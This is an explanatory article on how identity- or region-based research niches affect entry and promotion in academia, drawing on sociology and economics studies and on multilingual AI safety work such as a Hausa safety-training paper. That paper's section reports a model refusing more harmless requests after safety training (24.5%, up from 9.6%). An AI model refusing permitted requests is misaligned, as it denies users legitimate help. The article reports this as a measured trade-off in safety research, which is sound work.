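# Career effects of research niches tied to identity or region, and what they suggest for multilingual AI safety

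## What is an identity- or region-based research niche?

An identity- or region-based research niche is a research topic or post that others think suits a researcher because of the researcher's group, language or place of origin. A Black sociologist who studies race works in one, as does a Ghanaian epidemiologist who has a post on an international malaria project because the trial runs in Ghana. Such a niche can bring people into a science that would otherwise have had no room for them, but it can also keep them on one topic long after they want to leave it. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, work on how AI models behave in languages other than English is a young niche of this kind.

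A computer science student who grew up speaking Hausa in Kano, in northern Nigeria, might write a first AI safety paper that tests a language model in Hausa. In one existing paper of this kind, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The model refused every request, but Google's Gemini, which graded the Hausa, rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The researchers' own reading of the outputs showed that the model often failed to engage with the request at all. The refusal rate alone is therefore poor evidence of safety, since the model could hardly write anything in Hausa, dangerous or not.

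Such a project needs the work of a Hausa speaker. To teach the model to refuse properly, the team translated 10,000 examples from an English data set with Google Translate and corrected 3,000 by hand. The translation had softened the harmful passages, so the editors restored the harmful content. They also adjusted the level of formality and replaced Western organisations and scenarios with local ones. Training on all 10,000 examples raised the refusal quality score from 0.021 to 0.350 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model also refused more harmless requests (24.5%, up from 9.6%). The quality scores are only as reliable as Gemini's understanding of Hausa, which is a reason to involve a human speaker in grading too. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested safety in several African languages, and the researchers did all the annotation themselves. Each was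 a native speaker of the language in question or culturally familiar with it.

The Kano student's paper touches two fields. One is alignment research, which is about making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers develop training methods, such as having a model learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and others look for ways to tell whether a capable model has the aims it appears to have.

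Multilingual safety research studies whether AI models behave safely in languages other than English, and how to make them do so. Much of it consists of building tests. For example, the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers XSafety, a set of 28,000 annotated items in 10 languages. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) built a test for Indonesian and three local languages and found that models made for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial and local speech.

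### Entry and mobility

Whether research counts as an identity- or region-based niche depends on how other people see it, so the label is applied unevenly. An American who tests a model in English is seen as just testing a model. *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology*, a Society for Cultural Anthropology essay on how anthropology trains its students, asks whether anyone would assume that fluent English makes an Anglo-American student especially qualified to study other English-speaking Americans. People do make that kind of assumption about students with foreign names or faces. One of the essay's writers has heard that a project on China would be well received in grant and job applications, which is a mild case of channelling (the steering of researchers towards a topic by advisers, funders or employers because of who they are). The assumption isn't always wrong, since someone who knew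 the language had to put the harm back into those Hausa sentences. It goes wrong when people infer the skill from a surname, or overlook everything else the person can do.

Entry means getting a first post, grant, fellowship or co-authorship in a field. CVs, author lists and funders' databases make it fairly easy to date, but people who never got in leave no such record. Language skills can also lead to work that doesn't count as entry. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes a set of 2,951 test prompts that an annotator wrote directly in Albanian instead of translating them from English. An annotator on a project like this enters the field by being named as a co-author, not by earning an hourly wage alone.

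Mobility means later moving to other topics, to senior posts or to setting the research agenda. The usual measure of seniority is promotion, especially to tenure, a permanent university post. A researcher's first grant counts towards entry, and later leading a grant on a different subject counts towards mobility. Last authorship is another sign of seniority in the laboratory sciences and much of machine learning, where the last name usually belongs to the senior person who led the work. It is not a useful sign in economics or mathematics, where names are mostly in alphabetical order.

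Later topics are the hardest of these to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a different topic. Zaghouani has worked on hate speech data in Arabic and on safety tests for Chinese, Kazakh and Albanian, which makes four topics if counted by language but one, or perhaps two, if counted by type of work. The Hausa paper raises a similar difficulty because it applies standard alignment training methods to a language that few people had tried them on. Its authors have already moved into the wider field if the paper is classed as alignment, but are still in the niche if it is classed as multilingual safety. Researchers studying mobility have to set such rules before they count anything, and their results may depend on them.

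### Merton on insiders and outsiders

An identity- or region-based niche rests on a claim about knowledge, for example that a Hausa speaker will see things in Hausa data that others miss. In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the American sociologist Robert Merton treated such claims as a new form of an old problem, whether a person's place in society determines what that person can know. He thought the problem had returned because of the sharp social conflict of his time. As groups become more self-conscious and close ranks, their members tend to claim unique or privileged access to certain kinds of knowledge. Merton called this the doctrine of the Insider. Its harsher corollary is that Outsiders cannot gain that knowledge because of their social position. His main example was the call for a "black social science", which he took as the pattern for similar doctrines based on sex, age, religion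 or nationality.

Outsiders also claim to know a group better, because they stand apart from it and have no stake in what they find. Both insiders and outsiders still make such claims. *Lessons from insiders*, an article on victimology (the study of victims of crime), credits outsiders with an eye for hidden meanings and the freedom to ask naive questions, and notes that some people would rather confide in a "professional stranger" than in someone from their own circle. But outsiders also face complaints that they cannot properly understand or represent the people they study, and that they are slow to notice when a community has had enough of researchers.

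Merton rejected both doctrines because each person holds many social positions at once, which sociologists call a status set. He called a doctrine that lets a single position determine who can know what "necessarily unstable and inadequate". The Kano student is an insider to Hausa speakers everywhere by language, but may be a stranger to most farmers in the same state by education and a foreigner to Hausa speakers in Niger by nationality. Among people who train language models, the student is an insider and the farmers are not. Whether the student is an insider therefore depends on the question under study. Merton ended by discussing how insiders and outsiders exchange and combine what they know.

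Later writers mostly built on the middle ground. Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, argued that Black women who work inside institutions without fully belonging to them can benefit from this position, despite its obstacles, because they see from both sides. Corbin Dwyer and Buckle (2009), in *The Space Between*, asked whether qualitative researchers should belong to the population they study and argued against treating insider and outsider as the only two options. All of this work is argument about how people come to know things, and none of it measures whether insiders produce better research.

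Merton's distinction between the Insider and Outsider doctrines is not a theory of careers, but it becomes relevant to them once advisers, funders and employers act on one of the doctrines. The Insider doctrine gives an employer a reason to hire the Kano student for Hausa work, which helps with entry, but gives no reason to hire the student for anything else. An employer who believes the Outsider doctrine will suspect the student's Hausa work of bias and may prefer the same findings from someone in Berlin. On Merton's own view, the student should be able to work on Hausa or any other question, with different strengths in each. If the student entered through a niche and their career stayed narrow, limits on what they can know would therefore not explain it.

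### Why a gap in careers is hard to read

If people who enter through a niche have worse careers on average, the gap might come from a topic penalty, which falls on anyone who works on the topic, or a person penalty, which falls on members of a group whatever they work on. It might also be a selection effect, meaning that the people who enter the niche already differed from those who don't, and the niche itself did not affect their careers.

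An invented field of 200 young researchers illustrates the difference. Half of them speak a certain regional language. Of the 100 speakers, 80 work on AI models in that language and 20 work on general questions. Of the 100 non-speakers, 20 work on models in that language and 80 work on general questions. Ten years later, 30 of the 100 people who worked on the language hold a senior post, compared with 45 of the 100 who worked on general questions. Each column of the table gives one possible explanation for that gap, and each cell gives the number of people who reached a senior post.

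| Researchers | Topic penalty | Person penalty | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 speakers, regional language | 24 (30%) | 20 (25%) | 24 (30%) |
| 20 non-speakers, regional language | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| 20 speakers, general questions | 9 (45%) | 5 (25%) | 9 (45%) |
| 80 non-speakers, general questions | 36 (45%) | 40 (50%) | 36 (45%) |
| All 100 on the regional language | 30 | 30 | 30 |
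| All 100 on general questions | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A raw comparison of careers uses only the bottom two rows, which are the same in every column. Splitting the researchers by group shows the person penalty. In that column, speakers do equally badly on both topics, so changing topic would not help them, and the language work looks harmful only because so many speakers do it.

The columns for topic penalty and selection effect still match in every row. I built the selection column by assuming that topic and group have no effect, and that only having published before choosing a topic matters. Of the people who had published, 60% reach a senior post, compared with 10% of those who had not. Of the 100 people working on the language, 40 had published beforehand, which yields 24 senior posts plus 6, or 30. Of the 100 working on general questions, 70 had, which yields 42 plus 3, or 45. Nobody could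 discover that topic and group make no difference without knowing the researchers' records from before they chose a topic.

A fair test for a topic penalty therefore compares researchers from the same group and years, with similar records and supervisors, who did and did not take up the topic. A fair test for a person penalty compares people from different groups who work on the same topic and have similar records. Both tests are difficult in a niche because its researchers come mostly from one group. In the invented field, only 20 non-speakers work on the language, so different outcomes in three or four careers would change the result.

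The records also have to date from before the choice of topic. *Black on Black* (Harris, 2020), an article on Black sociologists and the disparagement of "me-search" (a dismissive word for research on one's own group), links the low number of Black professors with tenure to promotion rules that count journal articles and to the low rates at which journals publish Black researchers. If journals turn work down because of its topic, people on that topic will have fewer articles when they come up for tenure. A study that compares only candidates with equal numbers of articles will then miss this penalty, because it acts through the number of articles. Harris's case also suggests a penalty specific to Black scholars who study Black life, which neither a penalty on the topic alone nor one on the person alone would describe.

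Matching researchers on their motives is harder than matching them on their publications. Some people work on their own language because they plan to go home and teach, and a count of senior posts at famous universities would record their success as failure. Experiments avoid this problem by sending reviewers applications that are identical except for the topic or the applicant's name. This isolates the effect of that difference on one decision by one set of reviewers, but not its effect on a whole career.

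Even a comparison that perfectly matches people inside the field leaves out those who would never have got in without the niche. In the topic-penalty column, the 80 speakers who work on their language end up with 24 senior posts. If 40 of them had no other way into the field and the other 40 would otherwise have worked on general questions, then without the niche the first group would have reached no senior posts and the second would have reached 18. With the niche, each group reaches 12. The people who had a choice lose 6 senior posts to the topic penalty, but the 80 speakers together hold 24 instead of 18.

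## Do researchers choose these topics or are they steered to them?

In the invented field above, 80 of the 100 speakers worked on their own language. Some might have cared about it or known things about it that others didn't, while an adviser might have told the rest that this was where the money was. Someone who wanted the topic may have accepted that it would slow their career, whereas someone whom a funder pushed into it has a slower career because of another person's decision. In real data, researchers' backgrounds and topics are correlated, but it is much harder to find out why.

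### Race and topic in US journals

*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 by 1.6 million first authors working in the United States. The articles came from Web of Science, a database of academic journals that doesn't record authors' race or gender, so the team inferred both from names. For gender, they matched given names against lists of men's and women's names. For race, they used US Census data on the racial make-up of people with each of 162,253 common surnames. They counted each author fractionally across racial groups, in the same proportions as people with that surname, rather than assigning the author a single race.

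The study identified topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur in the same texts into topics and estimating how much of each text belongs to each topic. This produced 300 topics for the social sciences, humanities and professional fields, and 200 for health research. Suppose 70% of people with a woman's surname are Black and 30% are White, and her article is 80% about one topic. The article then adds 0.56 of an author (0.7 × 0.8) to the count of Black women on that topic and 0.24 to the count of White women. Summing over all articles gives each group's share of each topic.

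Black authors were overrepresented on racial discrimination, African American culture and Africa, and Latino authors on immigration, political identity, language literacy and Latin America. In health research, both groups wrote more than their usual share on racial disparities. The topics with the most women authors included gender-based violence, families, nursing and pregnancy. Asian authors were also concentrated on certain topics. One was China, but most had no obvious link to their identity, such as markets, consumers and firms in the social sciences and proteins and cells in health. A group can therefore be concentrated on a few topics without being in an identity-based niche.

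White authors were spread most evenly across topics. Kozlowski and colleagues concluded that White scientists enjoy a "privilege of choice" and that race shapes the topics of everyone else. Their measure of spread is a weak basis for this because it is based on how much a group's share varies between topics relative to the group's average share. A group that averages 75% of authors can exceed that average by at most a third, since no share can pass 100%, while a group that averages 5% can easily reach four times its average on one topic. The team acknowledged that the majority group could be expected to be more evenly spread, but still drew its conclusion about choice.

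Topics also differed in how often they were cited, from about 4 citations per article to nearly 16. Topics with more Asian and White men tended to draw more citations, while Black and Latino authors were over-represented on topics that drew few, which looks like a topic penalty. There were also gaps within topics, which look more like a person penalty. In the social sciences, Black, White and Latina women drew fewer citations than the other groups, whatever the topic. In health, men of every group drew more than women of every group. However, the comparison leaves out career stage and university prestige, and Kozlowski and colleagues asked for causal models that include prestige and topic choice.

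### What surnames get wrong

Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so counting only people whose surname almost certainly belongs to one group undercounts Black authors. Kozlowski and colleagues instead count each author fractionally across groups, which gives better totals but blurs the differences between groups.

Suppose 100 authors share a surname, of whom 10 are Black with 6 citations each and 90 are White with 10 each. The method doesn't identify each author's race, so it assigns both groups the surname's average of 9.6 citations. Black and White averages can then differ only through surnames that are more common in one group than in the other, so real gaps between these groups will tend to look smaller than they are, in topics as well as in citations. This may partly explain why the study found similar citation levels for Black and White men in both the social sciences and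 health. Many Asian and Latino surnames are more distinctive, so differences for these groups show up more clearly, which may partly explain why Asian authors looked the most specialised.

Authors whose surnames were missing from the Census list got the average racial mix of the other authors. A Ghanaian researcher with a surname rare in the United States would therefore count as mostly White, even when writing about a topic like malaria in Ghana. People also change their names when they marry or to fit in. The method treated gender as either male or female, and the team dropped American Indians and people of two or more races because there were too few of them.

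### Origin and field among economists

In the United States, surnames indicate region of origin better than they indicate race, and Singhal and Sierminska (2025) used them to infer region in *Who Studies What?*. They collected data on 8,848 people who earned economics doctorates at US universities between 2009 and 2018, and classified 8,185 of their dissertations into one of ten fields. They did this mostly by the subject codes that students give their own dissertations, and analysed the words of the abstract where the codes pointed to several fields.

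To determine origin, they used Forebears, a genealogy website, to find the country where each surname was most common. They accepted the match if at least 60% of the surname's bearers lived there, or 80% if the country was the United States. In doubtful cases they turned to CVs and, as a last resort, to ChatGPT with web search. They also checked 1,000 CVs by hand to improve the rules. This measure is closer to ancestry than to upbringing. An Indian-American with dual citizenship counts as Indian, and the method cannot distinguish a student who grew up in Lagos from one whose grandparents did. This matters more for the explanation that students choose topics based on their knowledge of a country, since that knowledge comes from having lived there or from family. An adviser who steers students by their names reacts to the same thing that the method measures.

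For four of the fields, the table shows how many percentage points more or less likely graduates from each region were to choose the field than graduates of North American origin. The model accounts for gender, year, type of university and some features of the country of origin, such as its colonial history. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Region of origin | Labour and health | Macroeconomics and finance | Econometrics | Development, growth and international |
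|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | −8.6* | +11.7* | +1.6 | +3.3* |
| Latin America and Caribbean | −8.8 | +17.7* | +8.8* | +2.9 |
| South and Central Asia | −8.8* | +10.0* | +3.6* | +6.2* |
| East Asia | −14.3* | +11.1* | +5.4* | +4.2* |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −5.0 | +12.2* | −1.3 | +13.9* |
| Middle East and North Africa | −11.7* | +10.1* | +5.5* | +5.9* |

The Latin American figure for macroeconomics is misleading because almost every country in the region is a former Spanish or Portuguese colony, and the same model subtracts 10.9 points for a Spanish colony and 7.4 for a Portuguese one. For a graduate of Mexican origin, the difference is therefore closer to 7 points than 18.

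The 13.9-point figure for African graduates in development comes closest to measuring a regional niche. But this field also includes economic growth and international trade, and a dissertation in it need not be about Africa. The figure also depends on codes that students choose themselves. When Singhal and Sierminska measured what the abstracts were about, those by graduates of African origin had a slightly smaller share of development and a slightly larger share of trade than those by graduates of North American origin. Students can choose codes to signal a specialism to employers, so some of the 13.9 points may reflect how African graduates present their work rather than what they study.

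Gender made a large difference, which varied by region of origin. Women from every region were more likely than men to choose labour economics, but nearly 45% of women of North American origin did so, compared with 25% of women of East Asian origin. Among graduates of Latin American origin, 24% of men and only 9% of women chose macroeconomics and finance. Singhal and Sierminska also reported that women of sub-Saharan African origin, unlike women from most other regions, were more likely than North American women to choose labour economics. That finding is unreliable because it rests on about 65 women. In the same model, the estimated effect of African origin on women's chance of choosing microeconomics is minus 100.3 percentage points. A probability can't fall by more than 100 points, so the model probably doesn't work for such a small group.

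Men with origins in the former Soviet Union were more likely to choose econometrics and microeconomics, which Singhal and Sierminska linked to the mathematical tradition in Soviet teaching. East Asian graduates' preference for econometrics could have a similar source, or professors may steer them towards it because they assume that East Asian students are good at mathematics. Singhal and Sierminska allowed for both self-selection and steering, and said that their data could not isolate the causes.

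### What sociologists list on their CVs

Peoples (2022), in a Duke University doctoral dissertation titled *The Significance of Racialized Networks in Contemporary American Sociology*, used a panel of experts rather than surnames to identify the race of 171 Black and Latino sociologists who earned their doctorates between 1995 and 2006. Of these, 78 of the 107 Black sociologists and 43 of the 64 Latino sociologists listed race and ethnicity as a specialty, 121 in total. Migration was a specialty for 29 Latino and 8 Black sociologists, and urban studies for 3 Latino and 25 Black sociologists.

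These sociologists listed almost four specialties each on average, so most of those who study race also study other topics. The sample has no White sociologists for comparison, but Peoples also reported membership figures for the American Sociological Association in 2020. About 40% of the association's African American members and 24% of its Hispanic members belonged to the section on racial and ethnic minorities. The section was not among the five most popular with White members, so fewer than 9% of them belonged to it.

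Peoples also counted teaching interests when people listed them together with their research interests, which most likely raises the count for race. If a department asks its only Black professor to teach the course on race, race ends up on that professor's CV regardless of what they want to write about.

### Interest, knowledge and duty

One explanation for these patterns is that people study what they know and care about. Peoples argued that most sociologists are drawn to aspects of society they can personally relate to. For example, over 70% of the members of the association's section on sex and gender are women. Belonging to a group can also give a researcher access that others lack. Simukai Chigudu, who teaches African politics at Oxford, said in *Who Gets to Study Whom?*, an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, that people who study their own countries often have insights and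 networks they can use in their research, but that this "can be quite limiting".

A sense of duty can have the same effect without any outside pressure. Peoples credited sociologists of colour in the 1970s with making race a central question for the discipline, which suggests that many of them saw a gap their White colleagues had left. In an essay for Inside Higher Ed, a Black American political scientist wrote that she sometimes wondered whether she ought to be studying race, because there were so few African Americans in her field. She decided that the answer was "of course not". She had loved European languages since she started French at school, and she went on to learn German and build a successful career studying immigration politics in Europe.

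Her essay also mentions pioneers in the study of race and gender who had to fight to study their own group. Others had told them not to take up these subjects because they were Black, Hispanic or female and could not be objective. This advice follows Merton's Outsider doctrine. Because these scholars were steered away from the topics, their work on them is strong evidence that they chose them.

But interest in one's own group is less common than the clusters might suggest. Singhal and Sierminska cite Antman and colleagues (2024), who found that economists from under-represented minorities concentrate in a few fields but, after accounting for their other characteristics, are not especially likely to study race.

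### Money, jobs and advice

The other explanation is channelling, where researchers are steered to these topics. Chisomo Kalinga was born in Malawi, left at eight months old and grew up in the United States. As a doctoral student at King's College London, she wanted to study how American fiction portrays HIV and AIDS, but could not get funding. A funding adviser mentioned that there might be more interest in a project on Malawi. Kalinga added Malawian literature to her thesis as a comparison and began to receive funding. She was the only Black woman doing a doctorate in her department, and told Sapiens that she had never met a White student "who was told to study their own".

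In this case, the same researcher received funding after changing her topic, so the funding clearly affected what she studied. It is less clear whether her race played a part. The adviser said the university wanted to fund more geographically varied projects, and funders may treat Malawi as a priority simply because few people have studied it, so a White student might have received the same advice.

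Other stories in the Sapiens article have the same ambiguity. Richard Wilk, an anthropologist at Indiana University, told of a Mexican anthropologist from a village that missionaries from one Midwestern church had visited for more than 75 years. The scholar wanted to study the missionaries' home town but could not find funding, even though Wilk thought the proposal was outstanding. Wilk and his colleague Anne Pyburn said that US universities still expect most foreign anthropology students to go home for their fieldwork, and often discourage American students from studying American culture. A general preference for research outside the United States could explain the Mexican scholar's failure to get funding and the advice to American students, but not why foreign students are expected to study their own countries in particular.

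The clearest case of a researcher being steered by origin is an East African sociology graduate who spoke to Sapiens under the name Deborah because she feared for her doctoral funding. Other academics had warned her against studying the Arab Spring uprisings in the Middle East. The Middle East is neither Western nor over-studied like the United States, so a preference for neglected regions doesn't explain the warning. Deborah believed that African scholars struggle to get money for topics far from home.

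Employers can steer people too. The political scientist who studies Europe recalled that, when she was a graduate student, faculty at other universities told her they would hire her if she studied American politics. According to her essay, departments often advertise jobs in US race and politics to attract minority candidates. Graduate students can draw conclusions from these listings even if nobody advises them.

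This steering can come from good intentions. Ron Kassimir of the Social Science Research Council, a US funder, told Sapiens that anthropology had tried to bring in scholars from communities that outsiders used to study. He said the instinct wasn't malicious but turned into an unspoken idea that scholars from the developing world should study their own societies. Pyburn and Wilk have tried to counter this by raising $500,000 for grants that would pay foreign scholars to do research in the United States.

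These accounts all come from people who noticed the pressure and were willing to talk about it, so they show that channelling happens but not how often. Scholars who took a hint without noticing it would not report pressure, and neither would those whose advisers supported whatever they chose. The political scientist's own advisers, for instance, told her to find a topic she loved.

### Why a cluster is not evidence of steering

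Kalinga and the political scientist both came under pressure to study topics that others thought suited them, but only Kalinga changed her project. A study that counts authors by race and topic would treat Kalinga's work on Malawi as part of a cluster and the political scientist's work on Europe as an exception to one. The Mexican anthropologist's project would not appear at all, because nobody funded it. Such a count records what people ended up studying, not the pressure on them, so a strong cluster isn't proof of steering, and the lack of one doesn't rule it out.

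Data on grant applications have the same problem. Kozlowski and colleagues mention that Black applicants to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to propose topics with low success rates. Those applicants may have cared about the topics, or advisers may have steered them to those topics years earlier.

It isn't always possible to separate choice from steering, even for one person. Kalinga told Sapiens that she doesn't regret the chance to understand her own cultural space better, but that it took the place of a project she was passionate about. She is now at the University of Edinburgh, where she studies how literature and oral traditions are used to discuss health in Malawi. She would presumably say, truthfully, that the topic interests her, but that interest developed partly because funding was available for it.

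As with the career penalties, better evidence would have to date from before researchers chose their topics. US economics students usually take one or two years of shared courses before they specialise, so a researcher could compare the interests they stated when they applied with their dissertations, and check whether students with foreign surnames drifted towards their region of origin more than others did. For funding, an experiment could submit Kalinga's original proposal under different names. Neither Kozlowski and colleagues nor Singhal and Sierminska had such data, and according to Sapiens there is little data even on who studies whom.

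The answer also affects predictions about what a more diverse group of researchers would study. Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that if US authors over the previous 40 years had matched the population in the 2010 Census, there would have been 29% more articles on public health and 20% more on immigrants and minorities. They called the estimate coarse, and it assumes that the additional Black, Latino and female authors would have chosen the same mix of topics as those already in science. If funders or job adverts steered some existing authors to those topics, newcomers with a freer choice would write fewer articles on them than the estimate implies.

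## Do these topics help at hiring and hurt at promotion?

Job adverts for posts on race, like those that the political scientist who studies Europe described, can help minority candidates get hired. But anyone hired must still win tenure several years later from colleagues who may value the topic less than the advert implied. *Epistemic Exclusion* (Settles, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a psychology department that hires someone for innovative work on racial minorities, then marks the work down in reviews because it uses new methods or appears in race-focused journals that draw fewer citations.

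If departments often do this, a topic can help with entry and then harm mobility. To show this, a study would have to follow researchers on a topic from the job market to tenure and compare them with similar colleagues on other topics. The largest studies cover only parts of that route. One team linked nearly a million dissertations to later careers but could not separate hiring from promotion. Another had the votes in 1,571 promotion cases but compared candidates by race, not topic.

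### Nearly a million dissertations

*Gendered knowledge in fields and academic careers* (Kim, Smith and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a dissertation's content affects its author's career, regardless of who wrote it. The study used the abstracts of 940,670 dissertations from US universities between 1980 and 2010 and inferred each author's gender from their first name. About 41% of the authors were women.

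They counted explicit references to women using a list of 124 words such as "women", "girls" and "her", then subtracted references to men, counted with a similar list. Both kinds of reference are rare, at about 0.2 each per 100 words.

They also measured how typical each abstract's vocabulary was of women's dissertations. For each year, they scored research terms by how much more one gender used them than the other. "Parenting" and "children" leaned towards women, while "war", "algorithm" and "machine learning" leaned towards men. An abstract's score was the sum of its terms' scores from the year before, divided by the abstract's length. The author's gender isn't part of the score, so a man's dissertation on parenting counts as feminised.

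Both measures are relative to the author's field. In sociology, a dissertation on how gender and race shape children's socialisation at school counts as feminised, and one on the structure of labour movements counts as masculinised. Kim and colleagues also included each field's average, because writing an unusual dissertation in mechanical engineering differs from working in a field where such dissertations are common.

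A graduate counted as successful if a later dissertation at a US university listed them as its main adviser by 2015. Only 6.3% did. The team estimated how each feature changed the odds of success, controlling for inferred race, the department's ranking, the year, the share of women in the field, and the publications of both the student and the adviser up to two years after graduation. The effects in the table are standardised, so their sizes can be compared even though the features have different units.

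| Feature | Effect on the odds of becoming an adviser |
|---|---|
| The author is a woman | −0.40 |
| More references to women than is usual in the field | +0.22 |
| More feminised vocabulary than is usual in the field | −0.26 |
| A field with more research about women | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A field with more feminised vocabulary | −0.77 |

A woman's odds were about 20% lower than a comparable man's. References to women raised the odds, and feminised vocabulary lowered them. Kim and colleagues let both effects differ by the author's gender and found differences close to zero. A man who writes about parenting therefore loses about as much as a woman who does, which makes this a topic effect. Women also have lower odds than men who write on the same topic, and this is a separate penalty tied to the person.

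The team expected women who wrote about women to do better than men who did, because hiring committees might credit the women's lived experience, as Merton's Insider doctrine would suggest. They found no such advantage.

The topic effect explains very little of women's disadvantage within fields. The coefficient for being a woman was −0.21 before Kim and colleagues added dissertation content to the model, and −0.20 afterwards. The first model already controlled for the field and its share of women, so this comparison leaves out whatever women lose by working in fields with worse prospects.

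The reward for writing about women is also smaller than it looks, because the estimate holds the rest of the vocabulary constant, and "women" is one of the words most typical of female authors. A dissertation one standard deviation above its field's average both in writing about women and in using vocabulary typical of women would gain 0.22 and lose 0.26, leaving it about where it started. The graduates who gained most wrote about women in vocabulary typical of men. In the most feminised fields, graduates with very masculinised dissertations were about twice as likely to become advisers as those with very feminised ones. Kim and colleagues gave the example of feminist studies, where they ranked a machine learning dissertation well ahead of a qualitative one. In the most masculinised fields, the difference was negligible.

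They read the reward as a modest correction for the past neglect of women as research subjects, and the penalty as an implicit bias against research associated with women. But vocabulary reflects methods as well as subjects, and a department may want quantitative skills for reasons unrelated to gender. There may also be a selection effect, because people who write about children and schools may be more likely to want jobs in school districts or clinics, where they would never advise a doctoral student. The model doesn't account for which jobs graduates wanted. When the team left out fields with many practical doctorates, such as education and clinical counselling, they found weaker evidence that feminised fields fared worse in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences and engineering. The field effect of −0.77 is the least reliable estimate in the table, because a field's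 vocabulary and its share of women are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

The choice of outcome, becoming an adviser, is a bigger problem for telling hiring effects from promotion effects. To become an adviser, a graduate has to get a post at a university that awards doctorates, keep it for several years and see a student through to a doctorate. A graduate who never got a post usually counts the same as one who was denied tenure. The reward for references to women could therefore reflect a large advantage at hiring that tenure committees partly reversed, or a small advantage at both stages.

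The outcome also misses careers at teaching colleges, in government, in companies and abroad. Kim and colleagues' main results held when they instead measured whether graduates published at least one paper ten or more years after their doctorate. But a single late paper is weak evidence of seniority, and neither outcome covers grants or a later change of topic.

As in Harris's account of Black sociologists, controlling for publications may hide part of the penalty if journals reject feminised work, so the full penalty could be larger than the estimate. The results also describe an earlier period in academia, since people who graduated in 2010 had only five years to get a post and see a student finish.

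### Credit for new ideas

Researchers from under-represented groups may also bring ideas that others in their field have missed, which could help their careers. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, using about 1.2 million US doctorates from 1977 to 2015 in the same dissertation database. They looked for dissertations that linked two concepts for the first time. Lilian Bruch's, for example, linked "HIV" and "monkeys", and Londa Schiebinger's linked "masculinity" and "justify".

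They measured novelty by the number of new links a dissertation introduced, and impact by how often later authors used each link. The median dissertation introduced four new links, about a fifth introduced none, and about half of all new links never appeared again.

Among graduates of the same university, discipline and year, women introduced more new links between concepts than men, and non-White students introduced more than White students. Later authors used women's and non-White students' links less often, however, and White men's links had more uptake than those of any other group. Hofstra and colleagues partly explained the gap for women by the kind of link. Women more often connected concepts from distant areas, such as "genetic algorithm" and "HIV-1", and such links had less uptake whoever made them. The pattern for race was less consistent, because uptake had no clear relation to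 how rare a student's race was in the discipline.

Students were more likely to become advisers and to keep publishing if their dissertations were more novel or if others used their links, but under-represented students gained less from both. With novelty and uptake held equal, students whose race was under-represented in their discipline had 25% lower odds of becoming an adviser. For gender the figure was about 5%, much less than the 20% in the study by Kim and colleagues. The two gender figures measure different things, because Hofstra and colleagues compared the minority gender in each discipline with the majority, and men are the minority in some disciplines.

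The gap widened as the ideas became more successful. At the median level of uptake, students of the under-represented gender were 4.3% less likely to become advisers than those of the majority gender. At two standard deviations above the median, the gap was 15%. Few students reached that level, which takes about 6.5 later uses per link, compared with an average of 0.79.

Hofstra and colleagues tested the effect of the author's group rather than the topic. They compared groups with equally novel dissertations on any topic, and didn't check whether the new links had anything to do with the author's own group. A Latina chemist's new link between two compounds counts the same as one she made because she grew up speaking Spanish. Their results suggest that researchers from under-represented groups get less credit for new ideas in general, which would affect them whether or not they work in a niche.

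Whether the lower credit is unfair depends on how good the ideas were, which counts of word pairs can't show. The National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group that opposes diversity policies, suggested that the article may show the opposite of what it claims about diversity. Less useful links would be taken up less often. But differences in usefulness less easily explain why students whose links had equal uptake still had unequal careers, although uptake is a crude measure of quality.

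*The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) argues that the single measure of novelty in Hofstra's study blends new combinations of concepts with work that bridges different contexts, and that these have opposite associations with gender. It argues that women's strength is in the bridging work, which it calls the most transformative for science, and that journals and editors undervalue this work. This explanation concerns how individual papers fare, so it is closer to a topic penalty. A penalty on bridging papers would fall on anyone who writes them, although women would bear more of it. The paper also found that women's papers were more novel and had more uptake in larger departments and where there was a critical mass.

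### Votes on tenure

At US universities, a tenure candidate's department votes first, then a college committee with professors from other departments votes, and then the provost, the chief academic officer, makes a decision. In *Underrepresented minority faculty in the USA face a double standard in promotion*, Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024) analysed the records of 1,571 promotion and tenure cases at five universities between 2015 and 2022. According to Inside Higher Ed, Spitzmueller declined to name the five, but they came from a group of eight that are almost all in the South.

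Black and Hispanic candidates received 7% more negative votes than White and Asian candidates and were 44% less likely to get a unanimous recommendation, after the team controlled for standard measures of research output. The gap appeared only in the college committees, not in the departments' recommendations or the provosts' decisions, so on average the extra negative votes did not lead to fewer promotions.

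A single no vote prevents unanimity, so small changes in how members vote matter a lot. If each member of a ten-person committee independently votes no 2% of the time, about 82% of candidates get a unanimous vote. At 5%, only about 60% do. Spitzmueller told Inside Higher Ed that one member with a negative attitude to minority groups is enough to prevent unanimity, and that votes are often anonymous and follow little discussion. The 44% figure could therefore come from a few hostile voters or from many voters applying a slightly harsher standard.

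A split vote may matter even when the candidate gets tenure. Masters-Waage and coauthors argued that senior colleagues who know about the vote may see the candidate as less competent and be less willing to collaborate. Damani White-Lewis, who commented on the study for the University of Pennsylvania's graduate school of education, also expected "cascading effects" on careers. The researchers did not track such effects, and Masters-Waage named them as a subject for later research.

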